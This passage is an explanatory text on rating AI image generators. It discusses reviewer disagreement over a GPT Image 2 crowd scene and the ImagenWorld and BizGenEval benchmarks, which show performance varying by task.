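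The same test shows how much a rating can depend on the reviewer. Everypixel advises against using GPT Image 2 for crowds, and its example, a picture of a busy Tokyo market, averaged 6.9 out of 10. One of the four reviewers gave it 1 on every criterion, so the other three must have averaged about 8.9. But only one of the four considered it ready for use, and two described distorted faces.

Performance also varies with the task in academic benchmarks. *ImagenWorld*, by Sani and colleagues, compared 14 models, which generally had more trouble with editing than with making new pictures, and more with screenshots and information graphics than with art or photographs. *BizGenEval* uses 8,000 checklist questions to test commercial work that ordinary tests neglect, such as slides, charts and posters. Variation between tasks doesn't prove that each task has a different best model, and closed commercial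 systems were ahead overall in *ImagenWorld*.
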